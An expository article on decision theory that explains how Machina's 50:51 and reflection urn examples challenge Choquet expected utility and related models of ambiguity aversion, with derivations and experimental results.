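# Machina's 50:51 and Reflection Examples: A Challenge to Models of Choice under Ambiguity

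## Ambiguity aversion and the Choquet expected utility model

The 50:51 example and the reflection example are two small sets of bets on urns whose contents the bettor only partly knows. The economist Mark Machina used them in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Rank-Dependence Axioms* (2009) to argue against Choquet expected utility, a model that economists had developed to explain why people avoid bets with unknown odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg had described bets that subjective expected utility, the standard theory of the time, could not accommodate. Choquet expected utility accommodates them, but Machina argued that it may have a similar problem, because it keeps part of the assumption that Ellsberg's bets had brought into doubt. Several other well-known theories of choice keep the same part, so the challenge also applies to them.

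### Acts, events and the sure-thing principle

An event is something that may or may not happen, such as the draw of a red ball. An act, or bet, assigns an outcome, here always a sum of money, to each of several events, exactly one of which will occur. Under risk the bettor knows the probabilities of all the events, as with a fair coin, while under ambiguity the bettor does not know some of them. *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) ties ambiguity to the quality of a person's information and separates it from judgements about which event is more likely. Someone may think two events equally likely and still put little trust in that estimate.

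The statistician Leonard Savage had proposed in 1954 to treat all uncertainty as if it were risk. In his model, subjective expected utility (SEU), a person attaches a utility U to each outcome and a personal probability μ to each event. An act f that pays x₁ if E₁ occurs, x₂ if E₂ occurs, and so on up to xₙ has the value

W(f) = U(x₁)·μ(E₁) + U(x₂)·μ(E₂) + … + U(xₙ)·μ(Eₙ)

and the person picks the act with the highest value. The probabilities add up in the usual way: the probability of "red or yellow" is the probability of red plus that of yellow. Savage did not simply assume that people have such numbers. He derived them from conditions on choice, and the condition that matters most here is the sure-thing principle.

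Suppose two acts pay the same amount if a certain event occurs. The Sure-Thing Principle requires that the size of this shared payment not affect which act a person prefers, because both acts pay the same if the event occurs and neither makes the shared payment if it does not. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes the principle as a form of separability, meaning that a person can judge what an act pays on one event without looking at what it pays on the others. The SEU formula satisfies the principle because a shared payment x on event E adds the same term, U(x)·μ(E), to the value of both acts and drops out of the comparison.

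### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Exactly 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody reveals, so there may be anything from no black balls to 60. Someone will draw one ball at random, and there are four bets on its colour:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| a2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| a3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
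| a4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

(Black and yellow together make up 60 balls.)

Most people choose bet a1 over a2 and a4 over a3. The usual explanation is ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known odds. Bet a1 wins with probability 1/3 and a4 with probability 2/3, whereas the probability of winning could be anything from 0 to 2/3 for a2 and from 1/3 to 1 for a3.

No set of personal probabilities can produce these choices. Set U($100) = 1 and U($0) = 0, so that the value of a bet is just the probability of winning it. Preferring a1 to a2 then means

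μ(red) > μ(black).

Preferring a4 to a3 means μ(black) + μ(yellow) > μ(red) + μ(yellow), and with μ(yellow) taken off both sides this becomes

μ(black) > μ(red).

The two inequalities cannot both hold. The preferences also directly violate the sure-thing principle, because a3 and a4 differ from a1 and a2 only in that the shared payment on yellow is $100 instead of $0, yet this change reverses the preference.

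Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He asked colleagues about hypothetical bets, then asked them to reconsider their choices in light of Savage's conditions. Some, including Savage himself, kept to their choices. Controlled experiments later supported Ellsberg's findings. In one that Machina and Siniscalchi review, MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979) varied the share of red balls in a 100-ball urn between 20% and 50%. The reversal was most common at 33%, close to the share in Ellsberg's example.

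The decision theorist Howard Raiffa questioned in 1961 whether such choices are reasonable. He argued that anyone who prefers a1 to a2 and a4 to a3 should also prefer a coin toss between a1 and a4 to a coin toss between a2 and a3, even though both tosses give an even chance of $100 whatever colour is drawn. Machina and Siniscalchi note that such arguments rely on collapsing a two-stage gamble into a single lottery by multiplying out the odds. Someone who treats the toss and the draw as separate stages need not accept that step, so the objection is weaker than it first looks.

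### Capacities and ranked outcomes

One natural response to Ellsberg is to keep weighting outcomes by likelihood but drop the requirement that likelihoods add, as a capacity C does. C assigns 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, and it never assigns an event less than any smaller event it contains. There are no other restrictions, so the capacity of "black or yellow" may exceed the capacity of black plus the capacity of yellow. The excess measures how little the person knows about the split between them.

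Replacing probabilities with capacities in the SEU formula does not work, however. Suppose a person's capacity is 1/2 for each of red, black and yellow, and 1 for the three together. In an example from Machina and Siniscalchi, a bet paying 7 on red, 8 on black and 9 on yellow would be worth 3.5 + 4 + 4.5 = 12. A sure payment of 10 is worth 10, so the person would choose a bet that never pays more than 9 over a certain 10.

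Choquet expected utility (CEU) uses an integral that the French mathematician Gustave Choquet devised in the 1950s. Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, developed the theory in a setting where the outcomes of acts can themselves be lotteries with known odds. Earlier versions of that work were already circulating when Gilboa (1987), in *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities*, gave the theory a foundation like Savage's, without any known probabilities.

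To value an act in this model, first put its outcomes in order from best to worst, x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ, and number the events to match. Write E₁∪E₂ for the event that E₁ or E₂ occurs. Then

W(f) = U(x₁)·C(E₁) + U(x₂)·[C(E₁∪E₂) − C(E₁)] + … + U(xₙ)·[1 − C(E₁∪…∪Eₙ₋₁)]

The weight on the best outcome is the capacity of its event. The weight on each later outcome is the increase in capacity when its event is added to the events of all better outcomes. The weights sum to one because each capacity added in one weight is subtracted in the next, leaving only the final 1. The sure payment of 10 is therefore worth 10, and no bet can be worth more than its best outcome. When the capacity is additive, the formula reduces to SEU.

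A capacity that fits Ellsberg's choices is easy to find. Take

- C(red) = 1/3 and C(black) = C(yellow) = 1/4
- C(red or black) = C(red or yellow) = 7/12
- C(black or yellow) = 2/3

With U($100) = 1 and U($0) = 0 as before, each bet is worth the capacity of the event on which it wins:

- W(a1) = 1/3 and W(a2) = 1/4, so a1 beats a2.
- W(a3) = 7/12 and W(a4) = 8/12, so a4 beats a3.

Black and yellow have 1/4 each but 2/3 together, and the order of the outcomes determines which of the two colours gets the extra 1/6. If an act pays most on black, less on yellow and least on red, the weight on yellow is C(black or yellow) − C(black) = 2/3 − 1/4 = 5/12. If the act pays most on yellow instead, the weight on yellow is only 1/4. In all six possible orders, red gets 1/3, whichever of black and yellow pays more gets 1/4, and whichever pays less gets 5/12.

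This expresses ambiguity aversion numerically, because the doubtful sixth always goes to the worse of the two ambiguous colours. It also agrees with Ellsberg's view that people who made these choices acted as though bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates implied, without expecting the worst. Gilboa drew the general lesson that an event's weight depends on its context, since it can change with the events ranked above and below it.

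### What remains of the sure-thing principle

CEU must relax the sure-thing principle to fit Ellsberg's choices, but it keeps the principle for comonotonic acts. Two acts are comonotonic if there is no pair of events such that one act pays more on the first and the other pays more on the second. Under the comonotonic sure-thing principle, as under Savage's, the size of a shared payment should not matter, but this holds only for acts that are comonotonic with one another both before and after the change. The comonotonic principle does not apply to Ellsberg's bets, since a1 pays more on red than on black and a2 pays more on black than on red.

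Chew and Wakker (1996), in *The Comonotonic Sure-Thing Principle*, identified this restricted principle as the common core of the rank-dependent models, which weight outcomes according to their rank and include CEU, its counterpart for known probabilities, and cumulative prospect theory. Wakker, Erev and Weber (1994), in *Comonotonic Independence*, treated the weakening of full independence to comonotonic independence as exactly what separates expected utility from the rank-dependent models. A challenge to the restricted principle therefore applies to the whole family.

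Machina's examples concern tail-separability, a consequence of the CEU formula. If two acts share a best or worst outcome on the same event, changing that outcome cannot alter their ranking, provided the order of outcomes stays the same. Suppose acts f and g both pay their best outcome, x, on event T. In each act the term for x is U(x)·C(T). The other terms do not depend on x, because their weights are differences between capacities, such as C(T∪A) − C(T), where A is the event that pays the next-best outcome. Replacing x with another sum that is still the best outcome in both acts therefore changes their values by the same amount. The same holds for a shared worst outcome, whose weight in both acts is 1 minus the capacity of the event on which the better outcomes occur.

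The acts f and g need not be comonotonic with each other, since they may order the events outside T differently. Tail-separability still follows from the comonotonic principle, given that people prefer more money and can name sums that leave them indifferent. A single sum c can replace everything f pays outside T and leave the person indifferent, and a sum d can do the same for g. Each act is comonotonic with its simplified version, so both indifferences still hold when x changes. The simplified acts differ only in c and d, so the person prefers the one with the larger sum, whatever x is.

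A shared outcome in the middle of the order has no such protection. Its weight depends on which events pay more, and those may differ between the two acts. Ellsberg's urn shows the contrast well. Take a red bet that pays $100 on red and nothing on black, and a black bet that pays $100 on black and nothing on red, and let both pay the same amount y on yellow. At y = $0 these are a1 and a2; at y = $100 they are a3 and a4. With the capacity above, and utility equal to money for simplicity, the values are:

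| Shared payment on yellow | Red bet | Black bet | Red minus black |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$60 | 8⅓ | 0 | +8⅓ |
| $0 | 33⅓ | 25 | +8⅓ |
| $50 | 45⅚ | 45⅚ | 0 |
| $100 | 58⅓ | 66⅔ | −8⅓ |
| $160 | 73⅓ | 81⅔ | −8⅓ |

The whole reversal happens as the shared payoff on yellow rises from $0 to $100. Below $0 this payoff is the worst outcome of both bets, and above $100 it is the best. Changing it within either range does not affect the gap between the bets. Even a payoff of a million dollars on yellow would leave the gap at 8⅓.

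That seems right for this urn. The payment on yellow changes which bet is ambiguous. The red bet has known odds when yellow pays nothing, but the black bet has known odds when yellow pays $100, because it then wins on all 60 balls that are not red. CEU can accommodate this switch because yellow's rank also changes. But ambiguity aversion does not guarantee that such a switch always comes with a change of rank. Machina designed his two examples so that the shared outcomes change only at the top or bottom of the order, where CEU requires the ranking of the acts to stay the same. Can such a change still alter the relative ambiguity of two acts?

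## The two examples and how people chose in experiments

### The 50:51 example

Machina's first urn holds 101 balls, each bearing a number from 1 to 4. Fifty of the balls bear a 1 or a 2, and the other 51 bear a 3 or a 4. Nobody tells the bettor how either group divides, so there may be anything from no 1s to fifty. E₁ stands for the draw of a ball with a 1, E₂ for a ball with a 2, and so on. The bettor chooses between f1 and f2, and then between f3 and f4:

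| Act | E₁ | E₂ | E₃ | E₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| f2 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| f3 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| f4 | $12,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |

(E₁ and E₂ together make up 50 balls, E₃ and E₄ together 51.)

The two acts in each pair differ only on E₂ and E₃, where they swap $8,000 and $4,000. From the first pair to the second, the payoff that both acts share on E₁ rises from $8,000 to $12,000, and the one they share on E₄ falls from $4,000 to $0. Both changes are in the tails, because $8,000 was already the best outcome of both acts and $4,000 the worst.

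The CEU formula gives f1 the value U($8,000)·C(E₁∪E₂) + U($4,000)·[1 − C(E₁∪E₂)]. The value of f2 is the same except that E₁∪E₃ takes the place of E₁∪E₂. Subtracting one from the other leaves

W(f1) − W(f2) = [U($8,000) − U($4,000)]·[C(E₁∪E₂) − C(E₁∪E₃)]

The second pair has four different outcomes, so its formula is longer:

W(f3) = U($12,000)·C(E₁) + U($8,000)·[C(E₁∪E₂) − C(E₁)] + U($4,000)·[C(E₁∪E₂∪E₃) − C(E₁∪E₂)] + U($0)·[1 − C(E₁∪E₂∪E₃)]

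For f4, again put E₁∪E₃ in place of E₁∪E₂. Everything that does not contain one of those two capacities is the same for both acts and cancels, which leaves

W(f3) − W(f4) = [U($8,000) − U($4,000)]·[C(E₁∪E₂) − C(E₁∪E₃)]

The two differences are identical, so under CEU anyone who prefers f1 to f2 must also prefer f3 to f4, whatever their capacity and whatever their utility for money.

Machina expected some people to prefer f1 to f2 but f4 to f3. Someone who thinks each group probably divides evenly expects 25 balls with a 2 and 25½ with a 3, because the second group has a 51st ball, and so would rather have the $8,000 on E₃. This favours f2 over f1 and f4 over f3 by the same small amount, about $20 in expected payoff. But f1 has known odds, with 50 chances in 101 of $8,000 and 51 of $4,000, while the chance of $8,000 with f2 could be anything from 0 to 1. An ambiguity-averse person might gladly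 give up $20 to avoid that uncertainty. In the second pair, neither act has known odds, so f3 has no such clear advantage over f4, and the extra ball may lead the same person to choose f4.

How convincing Machina's argument is depends on how one measures ambiguity. One measure is the range of expected payoffs across all possible contents of the urn. The expected payoff of f1 is always about $5,980, while that of f2 runs from $4,000 to $8,000. For f3 it runs from about $3,960 to $7,960, and for f4 from about $1,980 to $9,980. The range is $4,000 wider for f2 than for f1, and also $4,000 wider for f4 than for f3, so on this measure the increase in ambiguity is the same in both pairs. The argument therefore works only if losing known odds altogether matters more than making vague odds vaguer. Many people may well feel that way, but someone who does not has no reason to reverse their preference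 between the two pairs.

### The reflection example

The second example avoids this difficulty by relying on symmetry. The urn now holds 100 balls, of which 50 bear a 1 or a 2 and 50 bear a 3 or a 4, again in unknown proportions:

| Act | E₁ | E₂ | E₃ | E₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f5 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| f6 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| f7 | $0 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| f8 | $0 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

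(E₁ and E₂ together make up 50 balls, E₃ and E₄ together 50.)

The row for f5 read from right to left is the row for f8, and the row for f6 read the same way is the row for f7. The bettor knows as much about the balls numbered 1 and 2 as about the balls numbered 4 and 3, which Machina calls informational symmetry. Swapping the two halves of the urn should therefore make no difference, so f5 should be as good as f8, and f6 as good as f7. The bettor should then have reflected preferences, meaning that someone who prefers f6 to f5 also prefers f7 to f8, and someone who prefers f5 to f6 also prefers f8 to f7.

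CEU leads to the opposite requirement. In f5 the best outcome falls on E₂ and the worst on E₄, so

W(f5) = U($8,000)·C(E₂) + U($4,000)·[C(E₁∪E₂∪E₃) − C(E₂)] + U($0)·[1 − C(E₁∪E₂∪E₃)]

and f6 has the same value with C(E₃) in place of C(E₂). In f7 and f8 the worst outcome moves to E₁. This changes the weight on $0, but by the same amount in both acts. Hence

W(f5) − W(f6) = W(f7) − W(f8) = [U($8,000) − U($4,000)]·[C(E₂) − C(E₃)]

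A preference for f5 over f6 requires C(E₂) to be greater than C(E₃), which implies a preference for f7 over f8. But by symmetry, a bettor who prefers f5 to f6 should prefer f8 to f7. The same conflict arises if the bettor prefers f6 to f5, and it arises whether the bettor dislikes or enjoys ambiguity.

A defender of CEU can answer that the model is consistent with symmetry. If the two halves of the urn are interchangeable, then C(E₂) = C(E₃), both differences are zero, and the person is indifferent within each pair. Machina accepts the algebra, but replies that CEU therefore does not describe anyone who sees the urn as symmetric and still has a strict preference between f5 and f6.

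The dispute is therefore about whether indifference between f5 and f6 is plausible, and the two bets differ in a way a person could care about. With f6, a ball from the first half of the urn always pays $4,000, and only the second half is uncertain, paying $8,000 or nothing. With f5, both halves are uncertain. The first pays $4,000 or $8,000, and the second pays $4,000 or nothing. One bettor may prefer f6 because the payoff from half of the urn is certain. Another may prefer f5 because its best and worst outcomes don't both depend on the same unknown split. CEU allows neither preference if the person's beliefs are symmetric.

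### Tests of the reflection example

L'Haridon and Placido (2010), in *Betting on Machina's reflection example*, tested this on 94 students and found that over 70% violated tail-separability. Their urn held 20 balls in four colours, with ten in each half, and the payoffs were 0, 25 and 50 instead of Machina's $0, $4,000 and $8,000. Aerts and Sozzo (2015) give the detailed counts in *From Ambiguity Aversion to a Generalized Expected Utility*.

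The same students also faced a version that adds 50 to each of the two payoffs that the acts in a pair share, so that the changes happen at the top of the payoff order. The counterpart of f7, for example, pays 50, 50, 25 and 75 on the four colours, and the counterpart of f6 pays 75, 25, 50 and 50. The acts are still mirror images, and the two CEU differences are again equal, this time to [U(50) − U(25)]·[C(E₁∪E₂∪E₄) − C(E₁∪E₃∪E₄)]. Reflected choices therefore violate tail-separability in the upper tail as well.

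Aerts, Geriente and colleagues (2017) ran a second test, reported in *Testing Ambiguity and Machina Preferences Within a Quantum-theoretic Framework for Decision-making*. They gave a paper questionnaire to 200 colleagues and friends, who on average knew some probability theory but had no training in decision theory. Each person had to pick one act from each pair and could not declare indifference. They report no payment. In the table below, f5 to f8 also stand for their upper-tail counterparts.

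| Test | f6 and f7 | f5 and f8 | f5 and f7 | f6 and f8 | Reflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L’Haridon and Placido, lower tail | 44 | 24 | 11 | 15 | 72% |
| L’Haridon and Placido, upper tail | 47 | 33 | 8 | 6 | 85% |
| Aerts and colleagues, lower tail | 64 | 59 | 51 | 26 | 61.5% |
| Aerts and colleagues, upper tail | 80 | 50 | 54 | 16 | 65% |

In all four rows the most common choice was f6 with f7, the acts that fix the payoff for half of the urn. In the lower-tail version, 47% of L'Haridon and Placido's students chose this pair and 26% chose f5 with f8. Other accounts of the experiment report 46% and 28%, and say that more than 90% of the students expressed a strict preference.

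The baseline for these percentages is 50%, because CEU implies that a person with symmetric beliefs is indifferent, and an indifferent person who picks at random will make reflected choices half the time. If all 94 students had picked at random, about 47 would have made reflected choices, but 68 did. To reach that total, about 45% of the students must have had truly reflected preferences, even if all the others were indifferent and picked at random. The same calculation gives 70% for the upper-tail version. For the 200 people in the later test it gives 23% and 30%, which are much lower but still hard to attribute to chance.

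Aerts and colleagues, however, say that the results of their reflection tests do not confirm the earlier findings and may be compatible with CEU. In the lower-tail version, 115 people chose f7 over f8 and 110 chose f5 over f6. Since the majority for f5 was not statistically significant, they infer that people were on average indifferent between f5 and f6, and so not sensitive to informational symmetry.

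Averages can hide violations of CEU. If half of a group strictly preferred f6 and f7 and the other half strictly preferred f5 and f8, each act would get exactly half of the votes in its pair, although every person would violate CEU. Each person's two choices must therefore be considered together, and 123 of the 200 people made reflected choices. The later test shows a weaker effect than the first, and no clear majority for either reflected pattern in the lower-tail version, but it does not overturn the evidence against tail-separability.

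### The single test of the 50:51 example

There is much less evidence on the 50:51 example. Aerts and colleagues knew of no earlier test when they included it in their questionnaire, with payoffs of $0, $101, $202 and $303. The same 200 people answered. They were ambiguity averse as a group, since 125 of them made the usual pair of choices in Ellsberg's three-colour problem.

| Choices | People | Fits CEU? |
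|---|---|---|
| f1 and f4 | 59 | no |
| f2 and f3 | 17 | no |
| f1 and f3 | 57 | yes |
| f2 and f4 | 67 | yes |

A small majority chose as Machina expected in each pair, with 116 people preferring f1 to f2 and 126 preferring f4 to f3. But only 59 people, or 30%, made both choices. The largest group chose f2 and f4, as someone who cared only about the extra ball would. Of all the answers, 62% were consistent with CEU.

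The better evidence for Machina is that the reversal he described was more than three times as common as its opposite. Careless answers by people who otherwise fit CEU should produce both kinds about equally often. Some people do seem to weigh the extra ball against ambiguity as he suggested, but they are a minority, and the evidence comes from one questionnaire among the researchers' acquaintances.

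### Hedging across choices

To observe a reversal, an experimenter must ask the same person for at least two choices. Experimenters commonly pay for only one of them, drawn at random. Under ambiguity, this can distort the answers because the random draw lets subjects hedge.

Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, measured the effect with two bags of two poker chips each. One bag held a red chip and a blue chip. Subjects did not know the colours in the other bag, but a winning bet on it paid €10.20 instead of €10. In the control group, each subject picked a colour and made a single choice between the bags. About half took the known bag, giving up 20 cents to avoid ambiguity. In four other groups, subjects chose one bag for a bet on red and one for a bet on blue, knowing that one of their choices would be selected at random to count. Two of these groups also made further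 choices. Only 25% to 29% of subjects in the four groups took the known bag for both colours.

As in Raiffa's argument about coin tosses, a person who takes the unknown bag both times has an even chance of winning whatever colour comes out. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects considered their choices together in this way, while the other half considered each choice separately. It made no difference whether the random selection came before or after the draw of the chips.

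If L'Haridon and Placido paid for one randomly drawn choice, their students could have hedged too. Suppose that a person makes both choices in the reflection example and a coin decides which one counts. With Machina's payoffs, the possible packages are:

| Acts chosen | E₁ | E₂ | E₃ | E₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f6 and f7 | $0 or $4,000 | $4,000 or $8,000 | $4,000 or $8,000 | $0 or $4,000 |
| f5 and f8 | $0 or $4,000 | $4,000 or $8,000 | $4,000 or $8,000 | $0 or $4,000 |
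| f5 and f7 | $0 or $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 or $4,000 |
| f6 and f8 | $0 or $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 or $4,000 |

(Where a cell shows two sums, each has an even chance.)

With either reflected pair of choices, it no longer matters whether the ball bears a 2 or a 3. With f5 and f7, or with f6 and f8, it matters a great deal. An ambiguity-averse person who looks at the whole package therefore has a reason to make reflected choices, even if that person fits CEU perfectly. Treat each package as an act whose outcomes may be lotteries, as in Schmeidler's version of the theory, and assume symmetric beliefs. The advantage of either reflected package over the other two is then

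½·[U($8,000) − U($4,000)]·[C(E₂∪E₃) − C(E₂) − C(E₃)]

This is positive whenever the capacity of "2 or 3" exceeds the sum of the two separate capacities. A similar excess accounted for Ellsberg's choices. So if subjects could hedge in this way, a high rate of reflected choices does not by itself disprove CEU.

But hedging cannot be the whole explanation. The two reflected packages are identical, so a person who hedges has no reason to favour either. Yet 44 students chose f6 with f7 and only 24 chose f5 with f8, an imbalance that would arise by chance about one time in fifty. In the 50:51 example, f1 with f4 and f2 with f3 also form identical packages, but 59 people chose the first and 17 chose the second. In the questionnaire for which no payment was reported, people had nothing to hedge, but more than 60% of the answers to the reflection problems were still reflected.

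Experimenters could remove the hedge by giving each subject only one of the two choices and comparing groups. Under CEU, the share of people who choose f5 over f6 should then match the share who choose f7 over f8. Among L'Haridon and Placido's students, these shares were 37% and 59%, a gap that this design could detect. But in the lower-tail answers that Aerts and colleagues collected, the shares were 55% and 57.5%, because the two reflected patterns were almost equally common and cancelled out. Comparing groups would have missed most of the reversals in those answers.

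## Why other models of ambiguity aversion fail too

CEU conflicts with Machina's examples because of how it weights ranked outcomes. Several popular alternatives do not rank outcomes, but Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido (2011) showed in *Ambiguity Models and the Machina Paradoxes* that four of them also conflict with the examples.

### Four models that use priors

These models use priors instead of a capacity. A prior is a probability distribution that the person considers possible for the urn's events. EU(f, P) is the expected utility of act f if the prior P is correct.

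Maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989, values an act by its expected utility under the worst prior in a set C:

W(f) = min over P in C of EU(f, P)

Suppose C contains every possible split of the 60 black and yellow balls in Ellsberg's urn. The bet on black is then worth 0, as if none of the 60 were black, and the bet on red or yellow is worth 1/3, as if all 60 were black. The two bets with known odds are still worth 1/3 (red) and 2/3 (black or yellow), so the person makes Ellsberg's choices.

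The α-maxmin model blends the worst case with the best, using a fixed number α between 0 and 1:

W(f) = α·[min over P in C of EU(f, P)] + (1 − α)·[max over P in C of EU(f, P)]

With α = 1 this is maxmin, and lower values of α give more weight to the best case.

Variational preferences, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006, replace the sharp boundary of C with a cost c(P) for each prior:

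W(f) = min over all P of [EU(f, P) + c(P)]

The minimum cost is zero. Machina and Siniscalchi explain the formula as a game against a malevolent Nature, who picks the prior that hurts the person most but incurs that prior's cost. A prior with a high cost therefore affects the value of an act only if the act does very badly under it. Maxmin is the special case in which priors in C have zero cost and all others have infinite cost.

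In the smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), the person attaches a probability M(P) to each prior and averages over them:

W(f) = sum over P of M(P)·φ(EU(f, P))

If φ is a straight line, the model is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, meaning that it gets flatter as it rises, a good prior adds less than an equally bad one takes away, so the person dislikes acts whose expected utility varies between priors. Machina and Siniscalchi illustrate this with φ as the square root and two equally likely priors, one in which the 60 balls are all black and one in which they are all yellow. The bet on red is then worth 0.58 and the bet on black 0.41, while the bet on black or yellow is worth 0.82 and the bet on red or yellow 0.79.

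### The 50:51 example

Baillon and colleagues gave the four payoffs of this example utilities of 0, 101, 202 and 303. If the urn holds i balls marked 1 and j balls marked 3, the acts have these expected utilities:

| Act | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| f1 | 151 |
| f2 | 101 + i + j |
| f3 | 100 + i + j |
| f4 | 50 + 2(i + j) |

Let m be the smallest value of i + j that a maxmin person considers possible. The person prefers f1 to f2 if 151 is greater than 101 + m, and f3 to f4 if 100 + m is greater than 50 + 2m. Both conditions reduce to m < 50, so the person cannot choose both f1 and f4, as Machina expected some people to do. The α-maxmin model replaces m with α times the smallest value of i + j plus (1 − α) times the largest, and the two conditions again coincide.

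The result depends on the equal steps between the utilities. Suppose the top payoff had a utility of 1,010 instead of 303, and a maxmin person thought the urn held either thirty 1s and nineteen 3s or ten 1s and forty-one 3s. The four acts would then be worth 151, 150, 221 and 222, which gives the choices Machina expected. These are odd beliefs, since nothing in the urn's description links the number of 1s to the number of 3s. Still, the clean result is for payoffs equally spaced in utility, and an experimenter would first have to find such payoffs for each person.

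For variational preferences, a preference for f1 over f2 implies a preference for f3 over f4, though the converse need not hold. Under every prior, f3 is worth exactly halfway between f4 and 150. Because W takes a minimum over priors, W(f3) is at least ½·W(f4) + 75. If the person preferred f4 to f3, W(f3) would therefore exceed 150. But f2 is worth 1 more than f3 under every prior, so W(f2) = W(f3) + 1 would exceed 151, the value of f1, and the person would prefer f2 to f1.

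The smooth model with a concave φ has the same implication. Let x = i + j − 50. Switching from f1 to f2 changes expected utility by x, from 151 to 151 + x, and switching from f3 to f4 also changes it by x, from 150 + x to 150 + 2x. If x is positive, it is at least 1 because balls come in whole numbers. The second change then starts at least as high as the first, where φ is no steeper, so it raises φ by no more. If x is negative, the second change starts lower, where φ is at least as steep, so it reduces φ by at least as much. Switching to f4 therefore gains no more than switching to f2 whatever the urn contains, and anyone who prefers f1 to f2 must also prefer f3 to f4.

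### The reflection example

Let $0, $4,000 and $8,000 now have utilities of 0, 100π and 100, where π lies between 0 and 1. A sure $4,000 is then exactly as good as a chance π of $8,000. With k balls marked 2 and t balls marked 3, the acts have these expected utilities:

| Act | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| f5 | 50π + (1 − π)k + πt |
| f6 | 50π + t |
| f7 | 50π + k |
| f8 | 50π + πk + (1 − π)t |

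A mixture of f6 and f7 pays a lottery on each event, giving what f6 pays with one probability and what f7 pays otherwise. Under every prior, f5 has the same expected utility as the mixture π·f6 + (1 − π)·f7, and the same holds for f8 and the opposite mixture, (1 − π)·f6 + π·f7. In the four models, an act's value depends only on its expected utilities under the priors, so f5 and f8 must each have the same value as the corresponding mixture.

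Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion axiom requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either. Together with the standard assumptions of these models, it implies that a mixture of any two acts is at least as good as the worse one. If f7 is no better than f6, then f8 is at least as good as f7, and the person cannot prefer f7 to f8. If f6 is worse than f7, then f5 is at least as good as f6, and the person cannot prefer f6 to f5. So nobody who satisfies the axiom can choose both f6 and f7, the most common choices in the experiments. The argument does not require the person to see the two halves of the urn as symmetric.

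This one step covers three of the four models:

- In maxmin, the worst case of a mixture is never worse than the same mixture of the two worst cases, because a single prior has to be bad for both acts at once.
- Adding a cost for each prior, as variational preferences do, leaves this reasoning intact.
- With a concave φ, the smooth model gives the mixture at least the mixed value of the two acts under each prior, and therefore also on average.

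The argument extends to a much wider class. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty averse preferences*, found a general form for preferences that satisfy the axiom:

W(f) = min over P of G(EU(f, P), P)

The function G gives an act a score under each prior. The score never falls as expected utility rises, and the lowest score of an act with a sure utility t is t. Variational preferences are the case in which G adds c(P) to the expected utility. The smooth model with a concave φ can also be represented by a G with these properties.

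To see why choosing f6 and f7 remains impossible, take the prior under which a mixture of them has its lowest score. Under that prior, at least one of the two acts has an expected utility no higher than the mixture's, so its score is no higher either. That act's lowest score is therefore no higher than the mixture's lowest score, which makes the mixture at least as good as that act.

### The opposite pattern and α-maxmin

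A person who likes mixtures can still choose f5 and f8. For example, a maxmin person might think that either half of the urn could be up to five balls away from an even split, but not both halves at once. With π = ½, f6 is worth 45 in its worst case, t = 20, and f7 is worth the same. f5 and f8 are each worth 47½, because in their worst cases one of the two numbers is 20 and the other is 25. In the smooth model, a strictly concave φ also leads the person to choose f5 and f8, even if they treat the two splits as independent, because the average of two uncertain numbers varies less than either alone.

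So these models have an advantage over CEU, which rules out both reflected patterns for anyone with a strict preference. But the pattern they allow was the less common one in both experiments.

The α-maxmin model does not always satisfy the uncertainty aversion axiom, but informational symmetry removes most of the extra freedom this gives it. If the person has no reason to expect more 1s than 2s, or more 3s than 4s, then k and t each range from 25 − d to 25 + d for some d. Both f6 and f7 are then worth 50π + 25 + (1 − 2α)d. The weighted averages of k and t that determine the values of f5 and f8 range from 25 − e to 25 + e, for some e no larger than d, so both acts are worth 50π + 25 + (1 − 2α)e.

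f6 and f7 are better only if α is less than ½. But a person with such an α and symmetric beliefs about black and yellow would value Ellsberg's bet on black at more than 1/3 and choose it over the bet on red. An α-maxmin person can therefore choose f6 and f7 only by giving up Ellsberg's choices or by treating events differently despite having the same information about them. A convex φ in the smooth model has the same problem because it makes the person seek ambiguity.

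### The uncertainty aversion axiom

The case for the axiom rests on hedging. A maxmin person who thinks Ellsberg's urn could contain any split of black and yellow balls values a bet on black alone, or on yellow alone, at nothing. An even mixture of the two bets gives a half chance of $100 if either colour is drawn, so the split no longer matters and the mixture is worth a 1/3 chance of $100.

f6 and f7 each leave only one half of the urn in doubt, but a mixture of them leaves both halves in doubt and cancels neither unknown. Someone who wants to diversify may still welcome the mixture, but Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, argue that ambiguity-averse people typically dislike having more ambiguous events affect their payoff. The axiom does not distinguish a mixture that cancels an unknown from one that spreads the risk over two.

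The axiom alone, however, does not exclude Machina's choices, as Baillon and colleagues also showed. The argument against f6 and f7 also assumes that people follow expected utility when they know the odds. Suppose there are ten more 3s than 2s. Then f5 is ten percentage points more likely to pay $4,000 than the mixture of f6 and f7, but 10π points less likely to pay $8,000 and 10(1 − π) points less likely to pay nothing. Under expected utility, f5 and the mixture are equally good. A person who does not follow expected utility under risk may not be indifferent between them, and can then like mixtures and still prefer f6 to f5 and f7 to f8.

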